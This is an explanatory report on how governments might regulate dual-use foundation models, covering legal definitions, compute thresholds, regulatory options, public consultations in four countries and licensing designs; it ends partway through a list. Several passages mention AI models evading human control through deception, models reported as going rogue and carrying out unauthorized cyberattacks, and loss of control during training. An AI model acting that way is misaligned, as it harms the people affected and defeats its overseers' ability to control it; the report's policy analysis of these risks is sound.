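# Public consultation on how to regulate dual-use foundation models

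## What are dual-use foundation models, and what are the options for regulating them?

A dual-use foundation model is a general AI model that can help with ordinary work but is also capable enough to help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Since 2023, governments in the United States, Europe and elsewhere have asked companies, researchers and the public how to regulate these models. The options, which predate the technology, are to require approval in advance, require reports and audits, make developers pay for the harm they cause, rely on developers' promises, or restrict who may download a model.

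The United States has not yet decided how to regulate dual-use foundation models. President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord in September 2026 that relies mainly on voluntary measures, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Meanwhile, members of both parties support bills that would make safety duties mandatory, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

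### The technical terms

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a very broad body of text, images or other data and can be used for many purposes. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on foundation models. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine its output for each input. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the outputs. Most training is self-supervised, which means that the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training process compares the prediction with the actual text.

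Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, on a smaller set of examples. It changes how a finished model behaves, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it.

### The definition of 2023

"Dual-use foundation model" got its official meaning from the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed in October of that year. A model had to meet all of these conditions:

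- Its developer trained it on broad data. A program that has seen nothing but chess games drops out here.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", wording that leaves some room for other methods.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it so that it would.

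A model might meet the last condition, for example, by making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets. Or it might permit the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

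Which models the definition covers depends mostly on the phrase about easy modification and on the final sentence, under which safeguards that the developer adds for end users do not exclude a model. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents can still meet the definition, because a little fine-tuning may remove the refusal.

Unlike the other criteria, the minimum parameter count measures a model's size, which has no direct link to danger. A smaller model that acquired the same skills would have fallen outside the definition. The *Glossary* of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, notes that AI researchers use "foundation model" without any such minimum, and that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities.

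The agency also called the third example an "as-yet speculative" risk because the AI agents of 2024 could not independently carry out complex or open-ended tasks. By December 2026, AP was reporting that frontier models had gone rogue and carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. Such attacks remove the agency's reason for setting the risk aside, although they are not quite the same as deceiving an overseer.

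President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Later laws mostly use other terms for roughly the same models.

The usual term in the United States is "frontier model". The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks, with no minimum number of parameters. A foundation model becomes a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

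California's law addresses danger separately through the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. These are nearly the same as the three examples in Biden's 2023 order, which made dangerous capability part of its definition of a dual-use foundation model. California instead defines a frontier model by compute alone and requires the largest developers to assess the danger.

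The European Union's category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under the EU AI Act, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities". Regulators presume that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The threshold is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) warns that which models are the most advanced may change over time.

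### Compute thresholds

All these figures are compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. For an ordinary language model a rule of thumb gives the amount:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more.

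Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model's training compute is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about a third of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order and the state laws. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission but would have no obligations under the American threshold. With the same number of parameters, the model would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold.

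The Commission's own examples fit the formula. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes one, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission gives its compute as 7.5 × 10^22 operations, the same figure the formula yields. The other way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they achieved. In a second example, Nvidia H100 chips ran for a total of 370,000 hours and performed 6.5 × 10^23 operations, which is roughly half their rated peak speed. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so an estimate from rated speed alone would be far too high.

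Biden's order used a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which developers had to report to the government until the Commerce Department chose a better test. This threshold was not part of the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, because a much smaller model of that kind might be dangerous. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. Running at full speed, a cluster of that capacity would perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

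Regulators use training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities because a developer knows it before training starts, whereas capabilities can be tested only once there is a model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission chose compute for its guidelines because providers can estimate it easily and it combines the size of the model and the data set in one number. California's lawmakers wrote similar reasons into SB 53, which requires officials who review the definitions each year to favour tests that a developer can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify. A high threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford training runs of this size.

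The proxy fails in at least three ways. First, training methods improve. If developers learn to match the example model's performance with half the compute, and then halve it again, the new model takes 0.9 × 10^25 operations and falls outside the EU's presumption with its abilities unchanged. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, achieves the same result faster. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original text counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing cost more than $5 million. In Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the amended act, only the 10^26 test remains. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need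 further legislation.

The total computation used in training also leaves out computation at the time of use. Many current models do better on hard problems when they can work on them for longer, and a user can pay for this extra computation without anyone changing the model's weights. Two models with the same training total can therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

SB 53's compute total includes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that a developer applies to an earlier model, so a company can't lower the total by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. But removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning takes very little compute, so it may change the risk a lot while barely raising the total.

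One option is to treat the compute threshold as a presumption that officials can depart from. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act's criteria for this include parameters, data, and the types of input and output. Providers of models above the threshold can contest the classification, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains.

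The US government has gone further and dropped the numerical threshold. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, concerns "covered frontier models", and a classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models qualify. The director of the National Security Agency makes the final determination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Testing capabilities comes closer to measuring the danger itself, at least for cyber risks. However, developers cannot know before training whether a model will qualify, and outsiders cannot check the results of classified tests. The determination also does not consider biological weapons.

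### The options

One option is prior approval, or licensing, under which a developer may not train or release a covered model until an official body agrees. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act is a far-reaching version. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release.

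Under reporting and audit rules, the developer still makes the decisions about its model, but it must give specified information to the government or the public, and an independent body may check that information. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act takes this approach. Its requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

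Liability is a developer's legal duty to compensate people for harm, either because it was careless (negligence) or regardless of how careful it was (strict liability). Voluntary commitments are promises that no AI-specific law requires a developer to make. Limits on weight release concern only whether a developer may let anyone download the model.

| Option | When it acts | Who decides | What information the state needs |
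|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before harm: before training or before release | A regulator or other official body | Enough to judge the model for itself: test results, safeguards, security, and staff who can assess them |
| Reporting and audit | Mostly before harm; incident reports come after it | The developer decides on release; officials or auditors check its claims | Which developers are covered, what they tested and found, what went wrong |
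| Liability | After harm, though the prospect of paying may change conduct earlier | A court, once an injured party sues | Little in advance; the court needs proof of what caused the harm and, for negligence, of how careful the developer was |
| Voluntary commitments | Before harm, if the developer keeps its word | The developer | None for the promise itself; outside evidence to learn whether the developer kept it |
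| Limits on weight release | Before harm, and only before release, since nobody can recall the copies | A legislature or regulator sets the limit | The marginal risk: what open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other tools |

Much of the disagreement in the consultations is about the last column. Licensing requires the most from a government, because officials must assess for themselves a model that its makers may barely understand. Liability requires the least beforehand, but it applies only after damage has happened, and the damage may be more than any company can pay for.

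Most actual proposals combine these options. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into duties that the state can enforce. Large developers still write their own safety frameworks, but they must publish and comply with them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has circulated a draft federal bill that combines testing, public reports and outside evaluators with a narrow power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could use that power, and only by persuading a federal judge.

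Executive Order 14409 combines the timing of prior approval with voluntary participation. If a company takes part, the government has up to 30 days to examine its model before the company releases it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies a weakness in this approach, which is that a major developer can decline to take part.

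### The forms of consultation

A consultation is an official invitation to comment on a policy question or draft by a deadline. Consultations differ in what people see before they comment and in what the body receiving the comments must do afterwards.

A US request for comment is a published list of questions, and it does not have to lead to a rule. NTIA's request on open-weight models, in the Federal Register (2024), gave people 30 days to answer, and the answers informed a report to the president.

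Respondents to a request for comment can rely only on the quality of their arguments, but notice-and-comment rulemaking also gives them some legal leverage. The agency publishes the text of a proposed rule, as the Commerce Department did in 2024 for its reporting rule, and must consider the comments before making the rule final. If it ignores a serious objection, a court may strike the rule down.

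British and Commonwealth governments tend to begin with a discussion paper, which sets out a problem and possible responses, or a white paper, which sets out what the government intends to do. Both usually include questions for the public. By the white paper stage, ministers have often chosen a direction, and comments mostly concern the details.

The European Commission (2025) used a related method for its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. It published its preliminary approach and asked for views before adopting the final text. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the working paper proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations for classifying a model as general-purpose. The final guidelines set it at 10^23, which leaves out many smaller models. We can't tell from the sequence alone whether the comments caused the change.

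In a parliamentary inquiry, a committee of legislators collects written evidence, questions witnesses in public and publishes recommendations. The government normally replies but does not have to accept the recommendations. Witnesses face questions about their claims, which people who submit written comments hardly ever do.

Joint drafting involves participants most directly, because they work on the text itself over several rounds, with officials or independent experts as chairs. The EU drew up its code of practice for general-purpose AI this way. Joint drafting takes far more time than writing a single letter, which favours organizations with staff to spare.

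A government can also ask a small group of experts for recommendations. California's governor did this after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill on frontier models. According to a California Assembly analysis, the group published its final report in June 2025, and SB 53 was written to carry out its recommendations. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the act's definition of "frontier model", taking into account the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

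## How have governments consulted, and who answered?

Governments have used nearly all of these forms since 2023. The UK asked the public questions in a white paper, and Australia consulted on papers in 2023 and 2024. In the United States, NTIA requested comment on AI accountability in 2023 and on open-weight models in 2024. The Commerce Department also proposed its reporting rule, and the White House collected ideas for its AI Action Plan in 2025. The EU drafted its code of practice, and Canada asked for views on its AI strategy in 2025.

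The table below compares four consultations from 2023 and 2024. Only the American one, run by NTIA, was specifically about dual-use foundation models. The others were about AI in general, though three of the 33 British questions concerned foundation models. The British entries come from *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's official reply to respondents. The Australian and Colombian entries come from *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025). The American dates come from *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA notice that opened the consultation.

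| Consultation | Body | Dates | Length | Written responses | Published? | Did the government reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: white paper on AI regulation | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 29 March to 21 June 2023 | 12 weeks | 409, or 359 without duplicates, blanks and spam | A summary and the names of 207 online respondents | Yes, question by question, on 6 February 2024 |
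| Australia: discussion paper on safe and responsible AI | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | About 9 weeks | 510 | 447 of them; the rest were confidential | Yes, in an interim response on 17 January 2024 |
| Colombia: draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | Just over a week | 73 | Yes | Only in general terms, in the final roadmap of 12 February 2024 |
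| US: request for comment on open-weight models | NTIA | 26 February to 27 March 2024 | 30 days | 332, or 326 without duplicates | Yes | No separate reply; NTIA's report of July 2024 quotes many comments |

### Counting the responses

Published totals differ for some of these consultations. NTIA (2024) announced that it received 332 written comments. In *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025), Susan Aaronson, a professor of international affairs at George Washington University, removed the duplicates and counted 326. Her breakdown of the American respondents uses the lower number.

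She also says the American consultation opened on 20 February, six days before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. She may have taken the date from NTIA's advance copy, which set the deadline at 30 days after publication and left the date itself blank. Respondents who saw the advance copy therefore had a few extra days to prepare.

The British total shrank more, from 409 responses to 359. The UK government received 232 responses through an online survey and 177 by email, and its consultation page, *AI regulation* (2023), gives only the combined total of 409. Officials discounted 17 responses that were blank or contained spam and 33 duplicates, most of which came from people who had sent the same response by both routes.

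The British government also counted 364 individuals whom it had "proactively engaged". That figure is the sum of 278 people at roundtables, 42 stakeholders at outside events, 28 bilateral meetings and 16 regulators, so it seems to mix people with meetings and organizations. Adding the 359 written responses gives 723, but the government said it had heard from "over 545" different people and organizations, presumably because many of those who attended a meeting also wrote in.

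### Who answered in Britain

Most of the British responses came from businesses, trade associations and trade unions. Individuals were the next largest group, followed by universities, research groups and think tanks. The technology industry sent more responses than any other sector.

Arts and entertainment also ranked near the top because a number of organizations in the creative industries sent identical or very similar letters, mostly about AI and copyright rather than dangerous models. The government counted each letter as a separate response. This is defensible, since every signatory had a right to be heard, but it means an organized campaign could change the reported proportions.

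The government warned that its sample might not represent public opinion, and it held 19 roundtables partly to hear from people who seldom write in. Seven were with industry; six with regulators; three with smaller businesses, civil society and special interest groups; and three with academics and think tanks. The minister for AI also chaired a discussion with citizens during London Tech Week, where most people probably have an interest in technology.

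In the government's summary, "some" means between a tenth and a fifth of respondents, and "many" means a lot of them but no more than half. Each proportion covers only the people who answered that question. Officials also excluded from the figures 84 emailed submissions that did not follow the questions. No proportion is therefore based on more than 275 responses, and those for the specialist questions on foundation models may be based on far fewer. When the government reports that half of respondents considered training compute an inadequate basis for deciding which rules apply, this may be half of a fairly small group.

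### Aaronson and Moreno's comparison

The most detailed comparison of respondents across countries is by Aaronson and Michael Moreno, who studied the American, Australian and Colombian consultations. They chose these three because the governments had published the comments, the countries were in different parts of the world, and the two researchers had not compared them before. Their sample therefore leaves out the governments that are least open about what people told them, such as Canada, which withholds comments for privacy reasons.

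In what they call a landscape analysis, the researchers listed everyone who responded and grouped them by how they described themselves or their organizations. For each country, they then examined how and when the government had consulted, what background material it had provided, whether it had tried to reach a broad cross-section of people, who had taken part, and whether it had shown that it used the answers.

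Finally, they placed each government on a scale of public participation from IAP2, an international association of people who organize such exercises. The scale has five levels:

- **Inform:** the government gives people balanced information about the problem and the options.
- **Consult:** it obtains their feedback.
- **Involve:** it works with them throughout, so that their concerns are reflected in the alternatives.
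- **Collaborate:** it makes them partners in each part of the decision, including the search for alternatives.
- **Empower:** it leaves the final decision to them.

Aaronson and Moreno added two steps between "consult" and "involve". A government "acknowledges" comments if it recognizes that it has received them, and is "responsive" if it changes policy because of them.

The American and Australian respondents were quite different:

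| Type of respondent | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 (74%) | 161 (36%) |
| Firms | 30 (9%) | 106 (24%) |
| Universities, research groups and think tanks | 25 (8%) | 66 (15%) |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 (5%) | 65 (15%) |
| Business and trade associations | 9 (3%) | 30 (7%) |
| Government bodies | 0 | 5 (1%) |
| Other | 4 (1%) | 14 (3%) |
| Total | 326 | 447 |

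The Australian column uses the figures from the table in Aaronson and Moreno's paper, which differ from those in the paper's text. Business associations make up 14.3% of respondents in the text but 6.7% in the table, and government bodies make up 2.69% in the text but 1.3% in the table. The shares in the text add up to more than 105%, so at least one must be wrong, whereas the counts in the table add up to exactly 447. The text also lists 81 anonymous individuals in Australia, while the table lists 47. The United States figure is 81, so it may have been copied into the wrong paragraph.

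#### The United States

Most respondents to the American consultation were individuals, but this does not show that the public participated broadly. Aaronson found that most of those who gave their names had a direct stake in the subject, for example as computer scientists, engineers, artists or teachers. Very few wrote in simply as consumers.

About a third of the individuals, 81 of 241, stayed anonymous, which Aaronson considers an extremely large share. Some of them mentioned their profession to show that they knew the subject. Such comments are hard to weigh because readers can't tell, for example, whether a systems engineer who supports open models works for a company that sells services built on them. Uncertainty about privacy may be one reason people withheld their names. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the agencies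 it examined did not clearly explain how they post commenters' identity information.

The questions themselves probably put people off. NTIA asked nine main questions, divided into 52 sub-questions. Most respondents concentrated on one or two, some seemed confused by the list, and a handful sent in tweets or artwork. Databricks, a company that sells data and AI services, was one of the few to answer everything. A company with a policy department can easily answer a long list of technical questions, but a private citizen may need several evenings.

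NTIA did little to advertise the request outside Washington. Its head, Alan Davidson, announced it at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, more than two months before it opened. He promoted it again at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, six days before it closed. Aaronson found no sign of roundtables or other outreach, though she added that NTIA might have done some without publicizing it. In the later paper, Aaronson and Moreno dropped this caveat and wrote that NTIA had neither publicized roundtables nor worked with civil society groups. That claim is too strong, because *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA's report to the president after the consultation, mentions two public events with experts on policy and technology. Those events would still have drawn mainly people who already followed the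 issue.

#### Australia

Australia received the most responses of the three countries, despite having the smallest population. Its department published a discussion paper and background documents and kept the consultation open for about nine weeks. It also held three roundtables with ministers (64 participants), a virtual town hall (345), four other in-person roundtables (59) and four online roundtables (81). These events had 549 participants in total, slightly more than the number of written submissions, although some people may have done both. The department released no details about the participants, so Aaronson and Moreno could not check who attended.

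The paper suggests Robodebt as another reason for the high turnout. During the consultation, a royal commission published its report on this scheme, in which the government had used an automated system to claim back welfare payments, often unlawfully. The scandal had given Australians a vivid example of harm from automated decisions. If it did raise the number of submissions, that would be a reason not to treat them as a measure of concern about frontier models, which have little in common with the Robodebt system.

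#### Colombia

The Colombian consultation was the weakest of the three. The ministry released its draft roadmap two days before asking for comments, and did not attach it to the announcement on its website or social media. One respondent complained that the document was hard to find. The ministry posted the call on social media on 1 February, five days before the deadline.

Of the 73 respondents to the Colombian consultation, 42 were academics, 18 came from the private sector, eight from public bodies and three from civil society organizations. Only one was listed as an individual. These figures can't be compared directly with the American ones, because all the Colombian respondents filled in a personal form that asked about their sector of work. A professor who answered privately would count as academia in Colombia but might count as an individual in the United States.

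### Did the governments respond?

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that all three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none had been responsive or "really took the comments they received and changed policies". The evidence for this varies considerably by country.

Doubt about whether the government used the comments it received is strongest for Colombia. The ministry published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and didn't indicate what had changed. When Moreno asked, the ministry answered that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated the relevant ones. It may have, but nobody outside the ministry can tell which comments it incorporated.

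The Australian case is much less clear. The government's interim response summarized what people had said and connected their concerns to specific measures. It took up suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and one anonymous individual. After calls for specialized oversight, the government set up a temporary expert group to help design rules for AI, which worked until September 2024. Most people would call this a response. Aaronson and Moreno seem not to count it as one because they were looking for a change of policy, and a temporary advisory group falls short of that. Their test may be too demanding, since the interim response came five months after the deadline, which is early to expect new policy.

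NTIA is the hardest of the three to judge because it asked questions without publishing a draft, so there is no earlier text to compare with the final report. Aaronson based her criticism mainly on the report itself, which in her view "barely referred" to the comments and contained no details about the public response. When she tried to ask the agency about this, Davidson helped arrange a discussion with his staff for October 2024, but NTIA cancelled it, and Aaronson compared the experience to talking to a brick wall.

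Her description of the report is partly wrong. NTIA wrote that it had based its findings "in large part" on the comments and its other outreach, and its endnotes quote dozens of comments by name. One note on the marginal risk of open models quotes 17 of them, including those from Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Another gives several conflicting estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. NTIA also quoted the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which answered in May, well after the deadline.

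Aaronson is right on a narrower point, that NTIA never explained how many people commented on each side, what kinds of people they were, or which arguments changed its mind. NTIA used the consultation mainly as a source of expert material. The report's notes on marginal risk and on the spectrum from open to closed models quote almost only organizations, along with a few named specialists. Nearly three-quarters of the comments came from individuals, but an ordinary person who wrote in would have had trouble finding any trace of their comment in the report.

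The UK replied far more fully than NTIA, and its reply also drew criticism. In *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, Sanchez-Graells found "very little movement" from the original proposals. He is broadly right about the framework as a whole, since the government kept its general approach of leaving AI to existing regulators, but it did change some details. Most respondents supported the white paper's proposal for a central pool of AI experts to help regulators. The government instead announced £10 million to build up regulators' own skills, citing feedback from the regulators. Officials might reasonably defend this by saying that the regulators knew best what they needed.

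### Does low turnout matter?

Aaronson and Moreno also criticize all three governments for hearing from less than one percent of their people. This is not a very useful standard, because one percent of the US population would be more than three million comments, and an agency asking 52 technical sub-questions was never going to get that many or be able to read them.

A better objection to their criticism is that NTIA was looking for information, such as how long an open model takes to match the performance of a leading closed one. According to NTIA's endnotes, the Center for AI Policy estimated around a year and a half, Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, and Meta said no general estimate was possible. Good data from one developer might have settled the question, but a hundred thousand more comments from the public would not have. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a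 think tank at Georgetown University, suggested asking developers directly, but noted that they might be neither willing nor obliged to answer.

On this view, officials should worry more about gaps in their knowledge than about who is absent from a consultation. NTIA's main conclusion supports this view. The agency found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It had plenty of opinions by then, but only the companies could supply some of the evidence it lacked.

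Aaronson and Moreno's categories don't show whether the right experts took part. They separate firms from universities and individuals, but an individual could be a leading biosecurity researcher or someone with little experience of AI. To find out what was missing, someone would have to check whether each of NTIA's questions received an informed answer.

There are still good reasons to care about who takes part. The first is also about information. Aaronson argues that people who use AI or are affected by it may notice different problems from those who build it or invest in it. In NTIA's docket, for example, Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual abuse, reported that offenders were already using open models to make abuse imagery of children. A discussion limited to model developers and weapons experts could easily have missed this harm. But it took only one well-placed organization to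 report it, so this is mainly an argument for a wider range of respondents, and a larger number wouldn't necessarily help.

Their second reason is that the experts often have something to gain. Officials rely on academics and business leaders because AI is complicated and changes quickly, and many of these advisers work for or have ties to the main AI suppliers. Aaronson and Moreno add that these suppliers already have considerable political influence. If a consultation attracts mostly the same people, officials will hear from the same interests twice and may mistake the agreement for public support. The comments on open weights give some grounds for this concern, since most respondents favoured open models, while a 2023 YouGov poll that Aaronson cites found that more Americans opposed releasing powerful ones than supported it.

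The remaining reason is trust. Citizens who had no say over AI may come to see it as a threat to their safety or livelihood, and may reject both the technology and the rules for it. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, in which only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. The argument about trust is plausible, but it applies better to some consultations than to others, because people are more likely to care about having a say on whether companies may release dangerous models than on how to count the operations in a training run.

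Even if the authors are right that participation matters, their remedies may not work. They recommend, among other things, advertising consultations widely through celebrities and other trusted voices, holding regular online town halls, teaching people about AI, and making a special effort to reach groups without reliable internet access. Advertising would bring in more people, but the respondents would still be those who chose to answer. Aaronson mentions a 2020 Statistics Canada survey about COVID-19 that drew 37,000 volunteers, and the agency warned that even this number did not make the results representative.

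Inviting a random sample of people deals with the problem more directly. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, organized an assembly of this general kind in 2023, though without government involvement. She paid 40 participants from across the United States to hear from experts and discuss the risks of AI in areas such as health records and facial recognition. Forty people cannot represent a country precisely either, but they have time to learn about the subject before giving an opinion, and the places don't automatically go to people who already follow AI policy.

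A citizens' assembly would be a poor way to find out how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. A government that needs both technical evidence and public opinion could ask specialists for the evidence and ask a random sample of citizens which risks they are willing to accept. In its 2024 consultation, NTIA only asked specialists for evidence. Its request was not a good way to learn what Americans wanted, and NTIA didn't claim to have measured public opinion.

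## Should a model need approval before training or release?

Licensing became a serious proposal in the United States in May 2023, at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rules for AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

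That September, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a one-page framework. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The senators didn't specify how much risk would justify refusing a licence, how long a decision could take or how a company could appeal.

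The large companies disagreed about licensing in their answers to NTIA's 2023 consultation on AI accountability. OpenAI supported licences for future, highly capable foundation models. Google opposed a "Department of AI" and wanted existing regulators to oversee AI, with technical help from a central agency.

Congress passed no licensing law, and for the next two years most legislation on frontier models concerned transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei explains why his company, Anthropic, supported that approach. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He changed his position in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model proved so good at finding software flaws that it threatened banks and infrastructure. He now wants the government to be able to block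 or reverse a release.

### The parts of a licensing scheme

A licensing law has to specify which models need approval, what the developer must submit, who decides and by what standard, how long the decision may take, how to appeal, and when officials can withdraw approval.

The simplest way to decide which models the rules cover is to set a compute threshold. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes using scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. This would prevent a large developer from avoiding the rules by training a smaller model, but it would not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

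Anthropic's policy framework (2026) combines two of these triggers. It applies to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations, provided that its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds $1 billion.

As evidence, the developer would normally submit test results on dangerous capabilities, a description of its safeguards and an account of its security. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but showing that it can't is much harder, because a more skilled tester might have succeeded. So it matters who runs the tests and how much access they have. Anthropic proposes giving an independent evaluator the unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models and the right to reasonable answers to relevant questions.

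A law can require the developer to show that a model is safe enough, or require officials to show that it is too dangerous. This choice determines the outcome when tests are inconclusive. The law must also specify whether officials should judge a model's total risk or only the risk it adds beyond models already on the market.

If the regulator misses its deadline, the law can treat silence as approval or as refusal. Automatic approval lets an overworked agency clear models it hasn't examined, while automatic refusal lets it block a model by doing nothing. Delay is expensive for developers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, points out in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that they recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up.

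**Appeal.** An ordinary lawsuit could easily outlast those months, so a right of appeal helps little unless the court acts quickly. The regulator must also give its reasons, because a developer can't challenge findings it hasn't seen.

A regulator may need to withdraw approval if new evidence appears, for example when someone discovers a way around the safeguards. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them, so approval is in practice permanent. The law must also say when an updated model needs a new review. Anthropic's rule for publishing new safety documents could serve as a template. It applies when a model released for general access is materially more capable than its predecessors in one of the listed risk areas, or when a comparable model has materially weaker safeguards.

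### Before training or before release

Requiring approval before training would let officials act at the earliest useful moment, but with the least evidence. They could examine the planned compute, the developer's security and its record with earlier models, but they could not test the new model. Even the developer might not know which dangerous skills it would acquire. Officials would therefore have to forbid some training runs based on a forecast, including some that would have produced harmless models.

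Approval before release lets officials test the actual model. However, by then the developer has finished weights that someone could steal, and its own staff may have used the model for months. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of theft and proposes separate duties to protect weights and the systems used for training. It would also require risk reports to cover models used only inside the company if they are substantially riskier than the public ones.

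The main designs of 2026 focus on release. This makes sense for risks that come from users, such as a criminal asking for help with a cyberattack, because they don't have access until release. It makes less sense for loss of control, since a model that acts against its developer's wishes could do so during training or internal testing. To cover that case, regulators would need to combine a release licence with rules on security and internal use. Approval before training would cover it only if officials could predict such behaviour, which at present they mostly can't.

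### Who would have the power to block a model?

Amodei favors oversight modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Hassabis favors the approach of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman supports a third approach, a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models as leverage.

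Axios describes Amodei's agency as able to block a release immediately. That fits his essay, but Anthropic's more detailed framework is milder. A developer doesn't have to wait for permission. Instead, an agency reviews the published documents and the independent evaluation, and may act if it finds one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluations.
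2. The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
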